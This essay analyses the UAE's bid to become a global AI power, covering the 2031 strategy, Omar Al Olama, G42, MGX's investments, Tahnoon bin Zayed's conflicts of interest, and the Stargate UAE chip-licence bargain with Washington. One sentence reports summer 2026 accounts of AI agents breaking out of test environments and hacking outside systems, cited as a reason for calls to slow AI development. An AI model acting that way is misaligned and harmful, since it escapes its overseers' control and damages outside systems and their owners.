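# UAE leaders' case that the Emirates will become a global AI power

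## The claim, its spokesmen and the 2031 strategy

Since October 2017 the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has argued that the country can become one of the world's leading nations in artificial intelligence (AI), and it has set 2031 as the target date. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates on the Gulf coast of the Arabian Peninsula, with a small, mostly foreign population. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, holds nearly all of the oil, while Dubai, the best known, relies mainly on trade, aviation, tourism and finance.

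Three men make most of the case. Omar Sultan Al Olama, minister of state for AI since 2017, makes most of the public arguments. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the president, is national security adviser and chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that the government treats as its national champion. His view of AI is known mostly at second hand. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, after scholars from CSIS and other institutions visited the country in late 2024, cites a foreign official who said Tahnoon expects AI to do any human-level job in the near future. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, gave up his American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. He told a Dubai conference in October 2026 that the UAE could reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael,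 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

Peng's phrase relies on a few technical terms. Companies build AI models by *training* them, which means running enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, often for months, until the model predicts well. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer somebody. Both use *compute*, the processing capacity of those chips, most of which are in data centres and use a lot of electricity. Models read and produce text in *tokens*, small units often shorter than a word, and sellers usually charge by the token. A country with cheap power and enough chips could therefore, in principle, use its electricity to produce tokens and sell them abroad, much as it now sells oil.

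UAE leaders vary in how large a claim they make. In his foreword to the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, Al Olama writes of the country becoming "one of the leading nations in AI by 2031", while the executive summary refers to it becoming "the world leader". The president's office used the phrase "leading global hub for the technology" in mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers officials* (2025). Al Olama told Al-Monitor, "We need to take the lead." In a 2023 interview, the OPEC Fund's *We Need to be Leaders in the AI Revolution*, he also asked for "a seat at the table" where the key players discuss humanity's future.

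Becoming an AI hub and becoming an AI power are different ambitions. A hub is a place where people host, finance, use and sell AI, whoever built it, while a power is a state that can build, direct or withhold advanced AI by its own decision. Dubai is a hub of aviation in this sense, though the aircraft come from places like Seattle and Toulouse. The UAE could succeed completely as an AI hub and still need somebody else's permission for the things that matter most.

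### The minister and his office

The government appointed Al Olama in October 2017 and describes him as the world's first AI minister. Hours after his swearing-in, he called AI as it then existed "very narrow", according to The National's *Artificial intelligence can help humanity, UAE's new minister says*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In an AI-Driven World, Al Olama Makes the Case for Cognitive Breadth* presents the post as partly a signal to the outside world of how seriously the country took AI.

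In July 2020 the government added the digital economy and remote work to Omar Al Olama's brief, and in 2023 it also made him director general of the Prime Minister's Office, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. The World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* also lists him as director general of the office of Dubai's crown prince. He chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which oversees the strategy and has representatives from all seven emirates.

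Under the strategy, the office will "help broker" partnerships, "support" other ministries and train people. It has some money for pilots, and has paid for research on an algorithm that detects tuberculosis in X-rays. It can also introduce a foreign company to a hospital with useful data. But the strategy gives it no control over other ministries' budgets or staff, and no power to license or forbid AI systems. Al Olama can get more done in this role when the people around him know the prime minister is interested, so the 2023 appointment probably did more for his influence than the longer job title did. G42 and the state-backed investment company MGX have the most money and the largest machines.

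### What the strategy contains

The strategy's dates are a little muddled in common usage. The UAE Government's portal and the AI policy catalogue of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, both put the launch in October 2017, the latter in its entry *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025). The October announcement set out a vision focused mainly on better government services. Ministers presented further elements at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2018. The full document with the eight objectives is undated, but it describes a 2018 summer camp as past and the 2019 summit as still to come, so it must date from late 2018 or very early 2019. Neither the portal nor the OECD entry gives the day on which the Cabinet adopted it.

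The first of the strategy's eight objectives is to build a reputation as an AI destination, which the government concedes "relies heavily" on the other seven. Three others are to use AI in priority sectors, grow a local "ecosystem" of start-ups and investors, and put AI into public services. The remaining four cover the foundations of talent, research, data and governance. The government intends to begin with visible pilots that attract companies and researchers, who would then develop home-grown products for export. It acknowledges that it will need "a complete system of support" to move from adopting AI to building it.

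It is also frank about scope. World leadership, in the strategy's words, "does not mean aiming for leadership across all technologies and sectors." The government chose five sectors to begin with:

- resources and energy
- logistics and transport
- tourism and hospitality
- healthcare, where it hopes to lead in a few specialities such as rare diseases
- cybersecurity

This position describes a hub, and it is much more defensible than "the world leader in AI". The strategy dates from before ChatGPT, and its objectives reflect that. Objective 7 is about infrastructure for sharing data, and none of the eight objectives is about obtaining advanced chips or the electricity to run them. By 2026 the country's leaders were basing much of their case on those chips and that electricity. According to the headline of Stan (2026), *UAE minister*, Al Olama called data centres "more important than bridges".

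### AED 335 billion

The strategy's most widely quoted figure is the AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) that AI could add to the economy. The government's analysts used the national accounts to estimate how much each industry could gain from the technology then available, then added up the results. Their key assumption is that "automation happens to the full extent it can in each industry", in which case output would rise by 26%.

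Those two figures imply a starting economy of about AED 1,290 billion (335 divided by 0.26), which is roughly the size of the UAE's at the time. The gain is the difference between the economy as it was and the same economy with all possible automation already installed, so it is an upper limit with no date attached. A forecast would have to account for the cost of installation, how long firms take to do it, and what displaced workers do next. The foreword rightly says "up to", but retellings tend to drop that qualifier. CSIS, for example, says the strategy projects that AI "will contribute" the sum within six years.

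(In one respect the ceiling is too low. It reflects what software could do in 2018, and software can now do a great deal more. That makes it a poor guide in both directions.)

The strategy compares the government's estimate of AED 335 billion, or 26% of GDP, with one by the consultancy PwC of AED 353 billion by 2030, or 13.6% of GDP. The similar totals do not independently confirm each other. PwC worked from yearly productivity growth, and its percentage implies a 2030 economy of about AED 2,600 billion, twice the size of the one the government used. AED 335 billion would be about 13% of that larger economy. The strategy acknowledges that the resemblance is "almost a coincidence".

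The government used the same arithmetic to help pick its priority sectors, but its choices don't always match the figures. The strategy cites gains of AED 91 billion in resources and utilities, AED 19 billion in logistics, and AED 136 billion in "services and trade". It gives the last figure as the reason for choosing tourism, though that figure covers far more than tourism, in the hope that customer-service AI developed for hotels will spread to shops and banks. Finance, retail and construction are not on the priority list, although the government lists them among the sectors with the most to gain.

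Senior strategists told the CSIS group about a third, newer target, for 20% of non-oil GDP to come from AI by 2031. If non-oil activity makes up three-quarters of the economy, that is 15% of GDP, somewhat above PwC's estimate and a year later. The total could vary severalfold depending on what counts as coming from AI. If an airline uses AI to schedule its crews, the count could include the whole airline or only the money saved on scheduling. Al Olama's official biography adds a related goal, to double the digital economy's share of non-oil GDP within a decade, and one cloud-computing contract could plausibly count towards both.

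### Adopting what others invent

Al Olama's general argument builds on the country's existing strengths. "We are global leaders in logistics, tourism, and the airline sector," he said in Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy* (2026), and he argues that keeping that lead means bringing AI into those industries. He thinks the next 50 years will determine whether the UAE strengthens its position or becomes one of many countries competing for a smaller share.

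The case has a precedent in aviation and shipping, where the UAE was early to buy machines invented elsewhere and organised itself around them. By the strategy's figures, 60 million people a year passed through Dubai's airport and 26 million through Abu Dhabi's, and Jebel Ali was the largest marine terminal in the Middle East. The lesson for AI would be that early adoption beats invention and that waiting is dangerous. Al Olama made the second point in December 2025, when he warned that hesitant nations risk being left behind (*UAE an exceptional model in developing AI policies, says Omar Al Olama*, 2025).

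Some evidence supports him. Microsoft's researchers concluded in 2025 that a country can adopt AI quickly even without advanced models or data centres of its own, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates*. But this also means that widespread use is no sign that a country is on its way to having them.

The aviation precedent also has weaknesses. Boeing and Airbus sell aircraft and leave the flying to airlines, which gave a well-run Gulf carrier room to grow. OpenAI and Google run their own services and sell them directly to users in Dubai, so an Emirati operator has to find room between the inventor and the customer, and it isn't clear how much room there is. The strategy credits the country's position between South Asia and East Africa with an "enduring advantage" in transport, but position matters less for a product that travels by cable. The supplier of AI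 also keeps more control than the supplier of an aeroplane, since a company can switch off access to a model that it hosts, and Washington must license exports of advanced chips to the UAE. These differences don't defeat the case for a hub, but they make aviation weak evidence for anything beyond one.

Al Olama also assumes that light rules attract firms. In April 2025 he put acceleration ahead of what he regards as a distracting debate between regulation and innovation, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*. Companies probably like this. But in the strategy's own best example of attracting a firm, the draw was talent, not light rules. Amazon invested in a research centre around Stuttgart and Tübingen, in Germany, because the talent was there, and according to the strategy the UAE "does not have this kind of strong AI talent hub".

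His position faced a stronger challenge in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Over the summer there had been reports of AI agents breaking out of their test environments and hacking outside systems, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* lists among the reasons for growing alarm.

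Al Olama disagreed. In October he told the American channel CNBC that the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop. Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) relayed the interview to Emirati readers. Al Olama described his stance as "cautious optimism" and thought the global debate had turned dangerously pessimistic. He complained that companies calling themselves "laboratories" sound like charities working for the public good when they are businesses seeking revenue, and said governments should hold them accountable as businesses. He described Emirati rules as proactive but not restrictive.

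Amodei and Al Olama disagree over whether a government should be able to stop a company from building the next model, a narrower dispute than the metaphor of brakes suggests. Both oppose a general pause. Amodei's later proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), include outside testing and government power to block risky training. Al Olama also supports some regulation. In October 2026 he urged the major powers to agree on rules for AI in weapons (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes'*). In July he had argued at the United Nations that the world can avoid "tyrannical" AI and should give priority to wide access (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*).

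Two things weaken his position. He told CNBC that people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do, which is awkward for a minister whose country is betting on those abilities. The UAE also gives up little by declining to slow AI development, because the models at issue come from American companies and American officials would have to impose any slowdown. It does have a stake in the outcome, though, since slower progress at the frontier could reduce demand for the compute it wants to sell.

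### Who uses AI, and how anyone knows

In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of the UAE's working-age population used generative AI, the highest share in the world, according to the Microsoft figures in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). Singapore came second with 64.3%, while the share was 33% in the United States and 18.8% worldwide. The UAE's lead over Singapore had grown to nine percentage points from less than one in Microsoft's 2025 report, which put the two countries at 59.4% and 58.6%. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the UAE at 70.1% in the first quarter and ranked the United States, home of most of the leading AI companies, 21st.

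Microsoft's measure estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The company bases the estimate on anonymised usage data from its own products, not a survey, and adjusts for factors such as each country's mix of devices and operating systems (Microsoft, 2026). A person who tries a chatbot once counts as much as one who works with it all day. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the indicator and applied it to 147 economies in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They found that it rises strongly with GDP, so a rich country starts with an advantage. Microsoft is also not a neutral party, because it has invested $1.5 billion in G42.

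I would not expect any of that to overturn a lead of nine points, still less one of forty over the United States.

Heavy use is evidence that the UAE is a good market for AI, and probably that its people and employers are comfortable with it, but it is not evidence of who builds the models.

### Half the government in two years

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, set the government a much harder target, announcing that 50% of its sectors and services would run on *agentic* AI within two years. Agentic systems carry out a chain of steps on their own instead of answering one question at a time. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes "autonomous execution and decision-making". Responsibility for the rollout went to a taskforce under Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, not to Al Olama. Ministers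 and directors general will be assessed on how fast they adopt agentic AI, a pressure that a brokering office cannot apply.

It is unclear what the target is half of. The announcement mentions sectors, services and operations but gives no method for counting them. By June, Al Gergawi was speaking of federal "operations, procedures and services", according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026). Renewing a licence and auditing a company's taxes might each count as one service, though the audit is far harder. Officials' careers depend on the number, so they have every reason to automate the easy services first and to apply the word "agentic" loosely.

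Progress so far is modest. In May the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects*. Al Hammadi's *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* reports that officials were still building the necessary technology and data infrastructure. The target is also in some tension with Al Olama's own view, given in an October interview, that AI must earn trust through risk-based oversight before it gains wider decision-making powers (Ibrahim, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*).

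### Talent, and what an outsider can check

The 2031 strategy acknowledges that people were the UAE's weak point. The country ranked 35th in the world for investment in research and development. Full-time researchers made up 0.19% of its population, against 0.42% in the United States and 0.69% in South Korea. Automation also threatens an unusual employment bargain. Around 70% of working Emiratis had public-sector jobs, and the strategy cites an estimate that automation might affect 125,000 jobs held by nationals in government and administrative work.

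The strategy proposed a "virtual" institute to link existing researchers, along with visits by foreign professors. Abu Dhabi went further and founded a university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), on whose advisory board Al Olama sits. MBZUAI is the most serious answer to the talent problem, and the best test of it would be how many graduates and professors stay to work in the country. Official accounts of the wider talent drive tend to report how many people attended training, such as the more than 5,000 residents at the 2018 summer camp or the million whom Al Olama credits to a coding programme for the Arab world.

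The strategy's training targets are the easiest to check. It promises advanced AI training for a third of each year's science and engineering graduates, about 2,000 students, and for every senior government official. A ministry could easily publish both numbers. The AED 335 billion target can't be checked, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. The goal of becoming "one of the leading nations" can't be checked either, because it doesn't specify a ranking or threshold. As of December 2025, eight years after the launch, the OECD's entry for the strategy still listed it as not evaluated.

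## Turning oil wealth into AI holdings through G42 and MGX

Most of the money behind the UAE's AI ambitions moves through sovereign wealth funds rather than Al Olama's office. Abu Dhabi's government puts part of its oil income into these funds, which are state-owned and invest at home and abroad. In 2024 one of them, Mubadala, joined G42 in creating MGX, which buys shares in AI developers, data centres and chip companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed holds a senior post at nearly every stage of this process.

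### The sheikh's offices

Tahnoon is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. He chairs G42 and MGX, and Gordon (2023) described him as G42's controlling shareholder in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*. The newspaper Aletihad reported that in November 2026 he chaired a board meeting of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign fund. According to CSIS, he reportedly directs $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth.

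Tahnoon also sets the policy that the investments are meant to support. The president created an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tahnoon chairs the council, which Al Bayan calls Abu Dhabi's highest authority for AI projects, investment and research.

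The circle around him is small. Peng Xiao, Mubadala's chief Khaldoon Al Mubarak and the senior official Jassem Al Zaabi belong to the council and, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, to G42's board. All three also attended MGX's board meeting in October 2026, so the people who set the emirate's AI priorities are also present when MGX weighs a deal.

### What he says, and what others say he thinks

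Tahnoon's published statements are short and mostly about investment. After meeting Amazon's chief executive in January 2025, he wrote on X that investing in AI "strengthens the UAE's position" (Aletihad, *Tahnoon bin Zayed*, 2025). According to Al Bayan, he posted on 12 October 2026 about a meeting with Morgan Stanley's co-president, where they discussed how much capital AI's expansion requires and how the technology will affect work and markets. A week later he posted that MGX would focus on high-impact investments in the infrastructure and technology underlying AI.

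He made his largest claim at the council's meeting on 6 October 2026. According to Al Bayan, he said Abu Dhabi aims not only to adopt AI but also to help develop it and shape the economy built on it.

None of this is a prediction of human-level AI. The belief that AI will soon do any human job comes from the foreign official whom CSIS interviewed, and CSIS noted that Tahnoon had made no public statement on the matter. He has met Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Nvidia's Jensen Huang repeatedly, so he has heard the case for it. The belief would explain the size of his investments, but so would the more ordinary view that AI companies will become much more valuable. MGX's portfolio fits the ordinary view at least as well, since an investor who expected machines to replace all human labour would presumably want control of some AI companies, though it may not have been available.

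### How MGX built its portfolio

The council announced MGX on 11 March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Trends MENA listed its three investment areas as semiconductors, infrastructure such as data centres, and AI models with the software and applications built on them. MGX's backers expected it to reach $100 billion in assets. The target was still more than $100 billion in July 2026, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. Semafor reported that MGX aims to do about $10 billion of deals a year. At that rate, purchases alone would take a decade to reach the target, so the plan must also rely on the holdings rising in value.

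Two large commitments to infrastructure came first. In September 2024 MGX, Microsoft and the American investment firms BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners launched a fund for data centres and the energy to run them. The partners sought $30 billion from investors, which borrowing could stretch to $100 billion. In January 2025 OpenAI named MGX as one of the first four equity funders of the Stargate Project, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on computing infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. (Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is a later and separate project.)

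Stakes in the developers themselves came mostly through funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed valuation. The table gives the total size of each round or purchase because MGX seldom discloses its own share of the total. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) gives the months of the 2026 rounds up to May, and Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* gives most of the valuations. The National (2025) reported the Altera deal, and The Information reported MGX's position in Aligned, a large American data centre operator.

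| Date | Company | Whole round or purchase | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed September 2025 | OpenAI | Round at a $300 billion valuation | Investor |
| Reviewed September 2025 | Altera (chips) | 51% of a company valued at $8.7 billion | Partner of the investment firm Silver Lake |
| Announced October 2025 | Aligned Data Centers | $40 billion | Largest shareholder |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Investor |
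| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation | Co-lead |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-lead |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation | Investor |
| November 2026 | Isomorphic Labs (drug design) | $5 billion | Investor |

Calling MGX a "co-lead" of Anthropic's $30 billion February round can suggest a larger investment than it made. Days before the round closed, MGX was in talks to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). If it put in that much, it supplied at most about 3% of the total.

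By mid-2026 MGX was also investing other people's money. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that MGX announced on 1 July that it had closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above target, from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that Abu Dhabi had not relied on outside investors in this way before. Outside capital lets MGX join bigger deals, but MGX must also earn a return and pay its investors back, which leaves it less free to hold a stake to serve the state's interests. Al Bayan reported that at the October board meeting the directors discussed using some existing investments to return cash to early investors.

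### What a minority stake buys

The returns so far look excellent. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and Varghese reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at that day's close. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) puts the company's value at the same close at roughly $1.75 trillion, so the gain was a little over 1% of that. MGX's whole stake is worth the gain plus whatever MGX paid, so it is probably a low single-digit percentage of the company.

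A $20 billion gain on shares would equal more than a fifth of the $91 billion that the UAE hopes AI will add to its economy under its 2031 strategy. But GDP measures only what a country produces in a year, so the gain would not count towards that goal. Abu Dhabi could therefore become much richer from AI without the UAE producing any more of it.

Investment also brings access to deals. An executive told Bloomberg, in a profile that Semafor summarised, that MGX gets "exquisite opportunities that most people can't access". Its powerful principals and a New York office staffed with private equity veterans help it get them. Early investments can also lead to invitations to later rounds. The March round was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI.

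Goodwill is harder to value. The Stargate Project puts Emirati money into American construction while American officials decide which chips the UAE may buy, and people in Abu Dhabi have probably considered that connection. But goodwill gives the UAE no right to a licence, and the next administration may not feel it.

A shareholder with 1% or 2% of Anthropic can't choose what the company trains, demand a copy of a model, or stop it from cutting off a customer. MGX has also backed OpenAI and xAI, which compete with Anthropic. Investing in all three is a bet on the industry and doesn't give MGX control over its direction.

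MGX has more say in data centres, but much of that property is abroad. Aligned's buildings are under American jurisdiction. In France, MGX plans a campus that could draw up to 3 gigawatts of electricity, with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral. Mistral will have priority access to the computing capacity, according to Varghese. MGX can earn rent in both countries without the UAE gaining any computing capacity it could use in a dispute.

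In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, now sits on G42's board. The deal reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft services or AI chips for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. MGX has disclosed no comparable rights over Anthropic or OpenAI. Microsoft's leverage came less from its shares than from supplying technology that G42 could not easily get elsewhere.

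### G42 changes sides

G42 had to give up a lot to get that investment. The company was founded in 2018 and takes its name from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In its early years it worked with both American and Chinese companies. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker under American sanctions, supplied its technology infrastructure, and G42's investment arm held shares in Chinese firms.

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to cut those ties, and that the CIA had produced a classified report on Peng. According to Gordon, Peng was asked about the story on stage in Abu Dhabi that week and said he had not "finished reading" it. Talal Al Kaissi, another G42 executive, told the newspaper that the company was working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier" and that its operations complied fully with regulations.

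By December Peng had chosen the United States over China. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times. A G42 representative later told the CSIS group that the company had sold its passive holdings in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor that November. G42 also removed Chinese hardware that it estimated had cost $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good part of its value. In June 2024 Al Olama predicted "complete alignment between the UAE and the U.S." on AI.

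CSIS gives several reasons for doubt. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a newer Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoon also oversees. China did not complain publicly, though it has retaliated when other countries removed its equipment, and CSIS wonders whether the two governments had a quiet understanding. The state telecoms company e& still works with Huawei and also owned 40% of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. One government strategist called a complete break with China "anathema" to Emirati policymakers.

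G42 replies that it has submitted to unusual scrutiny. It told the visitors it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 American government security controls and that it checks customers closely, particularly those who train advanced models. An executive complained that compliance had made G42 so expensive it was losing business to less careful rivals. CSIS thought many of the controls looked like ordinary practice for a commercial data centre.

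The most serious of these doubts concerns the removal of Huawei hardware. The United States fears that China could get access to advanced chips or models in Abu Dhabi, and Huawei equipment in the same building might help it do so, whereas a passive holding in ByteDance would not. The removal is also the best-documented part of the story, since officials at Microsoft, which had $1.5 billion at stake, said their staff had watched it happen. The Lunate transfer damages G42's credibility more than American security. The company's fund said it had "divested from all its investments in China", but if Bloomberg was right, the shares had moved from one of Tahnoon's companies to another.

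"Complete alignment" makes most sense as a promise about AI alone. A top official told CSIS that decoupling was necessary "in that isolated part of our economy". Officials also said repeatedly that they were willing to decouple mainly because they thought American technology was ahead, so the promise depends on that lead.

### One man, several roles

Critics object that Tahnoon oversees intelligence work as national security adviser while also chairing G42, the country's main AI company. CSIS cites a January 2025 *Wired* profile about years of covert hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm. The targets included journalists and human rights activists. After a scandal in 2019, DarkMatter dissolved, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. This history and Tahnoon's security role make it harder for G42 than for most companies to persuade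 foreigners that it won't misuse their data.

Peng responded in 2023 that G42 is accountable for keeping its partners' data safe, but conceded that the company loses control once a client has the data or models. Microsoft's contract is a stronger safeguard because an outsider can enforce it, though its reported ban on surveillance covers only Microsoft's services and AI chips.

Tahnoon's investment roles also create a conflict of interest. He leads the council that sets AI policy, chairs the fund that invests under it, and reportedly controls a company that co-founded the fund. No obviously independent person checks those decisions. Abu Dhabi's defenders can fairly say that this arrangement is why it moves quickly, and they can cite MGX's results. But speed is a weak justification for a conflict of interest, and almost any AI investor looks good in a rising market.

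Tahnoon's reported dealings with President Donald Trump's family have drawn the sharpest criticism. A UAE-backed investor linked to him reportedly paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. The deal's timing and the Nvidia chip export approvals that followed it came under renewed scrutiny in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). In August, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Tahnoon was also behind the largest stake in the holding company for the family's planned crypto bank, as summarised in CNBC's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ backs 49% stake in Trump family’s crypto bank venture*.

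The order of events does not prove a bargain. The Biden administration had reportedly approved chip exports to a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, and American companies had their own reasons to want the sales. But even without a bargain, a conflict of interest exists whenever an official's family has money at stake with someone who needs approval from that official's government.

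UAE officials told the CSIS group that they needed stability from Washington across changes of administration. A business tie to one president's family works against that, because it gives the next administration a reason to review whatever this one approved.

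## Stargate UAE and what it depends on

The largest Emirati project that needs American approval is a data centre campus in the desert outside Abu Dhabi. Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended its unveiling on 15 May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres on 10 square miles, the largest such site outside the United States, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the electricity use of 700,000 homes (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

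A week later G42 and its foreign partners announced the first fifth of the campus, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 chips, Cisco provides networking and security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. The first 200 MW would start up in 2026, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025). Reuters later put the cost of the whole cluster at $30 billion. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centres, estimates the cost at $37.9 billion and thinks G42 probably owns the chips OpenAI will use.

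Work began quickly. By October 2025 Khazna, G42's data centre subsidiary, had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and aimed to finish the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). In December Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief, narrowed the date for the first 200 MW to the third quarter of 2026. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that more than 5,000 people were working on the site.

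### Whose hub?

Tahnoon said the campus was "strengthening the UAE's position as a hub for cutting-edge research". In its announcement, the US Commerce Department described the country as "on track to become a global AI hub", from which American companies could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres.

The word "hub" is accurate because the published terms allow only American hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud businesses, such as Microsoft and Google) and approved cloud providers to use the computing capacity. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that "American companies will operate the data centers" and called the agreement a milestone towards "U.S. AI dominance".

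Larry Ellison of Oracle went further, saying that Stargate UAE "sets a new standard for digital sovereignty". That claim is much harder to defend, because OpenAI decides which of its models run there, who gets an account and what they may do with it. An Emirati ministry that connects its data to the site may benefit from faster service and from keeping its data in the country, but it is still the customer of an American company that can close its account.

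The UAE does have some control over the site, because the buildings are on its land. It could cut off the electricity or, in an extreme case, seize the chips. Cutting off the electricity would do OpenAI limited harm while the company has larger sites in the United States. If the UAE seized the chips, it could use them to run freely downloadable models until the chips wore out, which is one reason some Americans worry about sending them. But after a seizure, Washington would be very unlikely to license any more.

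### The bargain with Washington

The two governments call their arrangement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE cuts its AI ties with China and invests in American data centres, as G42 and MGX had already begun to do. It also accepts security conditions, including preventing chip diversion and working with American officials on "know-your-customer" checks, so that both governments know who is using the machines.

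In return, the United States grants its companies export licences to sell the UAE advanced chips and other technology. Each licence permits a shipment to a named foreign buyer.

G42 has already got rid of its Huawei equipment, and the money MGX has put into buildings in Texas is hard to get back. The American chips arrive in batches, so Washington can look at Emirati behaviour before it approves the next one. This gives the United States most of the leverage for as long as the UAE wants more chips.

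### Chip licences so far

The first chip licences came before the campus, when the Biden administration reportedly approved chips for Microsoft's facility in late 2024. Those were Nvidia H100s, an older model. The May 2025 announcement included no licences. Five months later, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that American export rules for the most advanced chips were still undefined. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Al Mubarak said the UAE had only a "couple of thousand" chips at the time. He compared the change to accelerating from 5 km an hour to 250, a fiftyfold increase, but his own figures imply an increase closer to seventeenfold. In January 2026 G42 (2026) referred to "recent U.S. approvals" in a press release but gave no new number.

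Each GB300 processor, with its share of the server around it, draws roughly 2 kilowatts, so 35,000 of them would use about 70 MW, a third of the 200 MW first phase. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a unit with two processors. If the department was counting those, the figure is 140 MW. Either way, G42 needs more chips to fill the first phase, under another licence of its own or a partner's.

Epoch AI notes that reported agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 chips a year. That would fill 200 MW in about a year, but a full gigawatt would need around 500,000 of these chips. Newer chips draw more power each, so the actual number should be lower. Even so, finishing Stargate UAE on time would require getting enough chips as well as completing the buildings.

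Washington could refuse the next licence, approve fewer chips or add conditions. American export rules also let the Commerce Department suspend or revoke an existing licence, which would stop any undelivered chips. The US government can't easily retrieve chips already in Abu Dhabi, but it could block spare parts and replacements, and such chips become outdated within a few years. A new administration could do all this without asking Congress, because the partnership is a framework between two governments, not a treaty.

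### The argument in Washington

Supporters of the deal mostly argue that it ties the UAE to American technology. As CSIS describes the reasoning, countries that could side with either the United States or China will accept conditions to get the better product, and China can't yet supply a comparable package of chips, models and cloud services at scale. At Davos in January 2026, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the UAE and G42 a critical partner, according to G42's press release.

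In October 2025, Amos Hochstein, a former American energy envoy, said he would rather work with the UAE than with Spain, which he accused of putting Huawei in its intelligence systems. He also said the United States had "never been able to restrict technology" and should court allies who might otherwise turn to China. But the bargain with Abu Dhabi works only if the United States can restrict technology, because the UAE would have had little reason to give up Huawei if it could get equivalent chips elsewhere.

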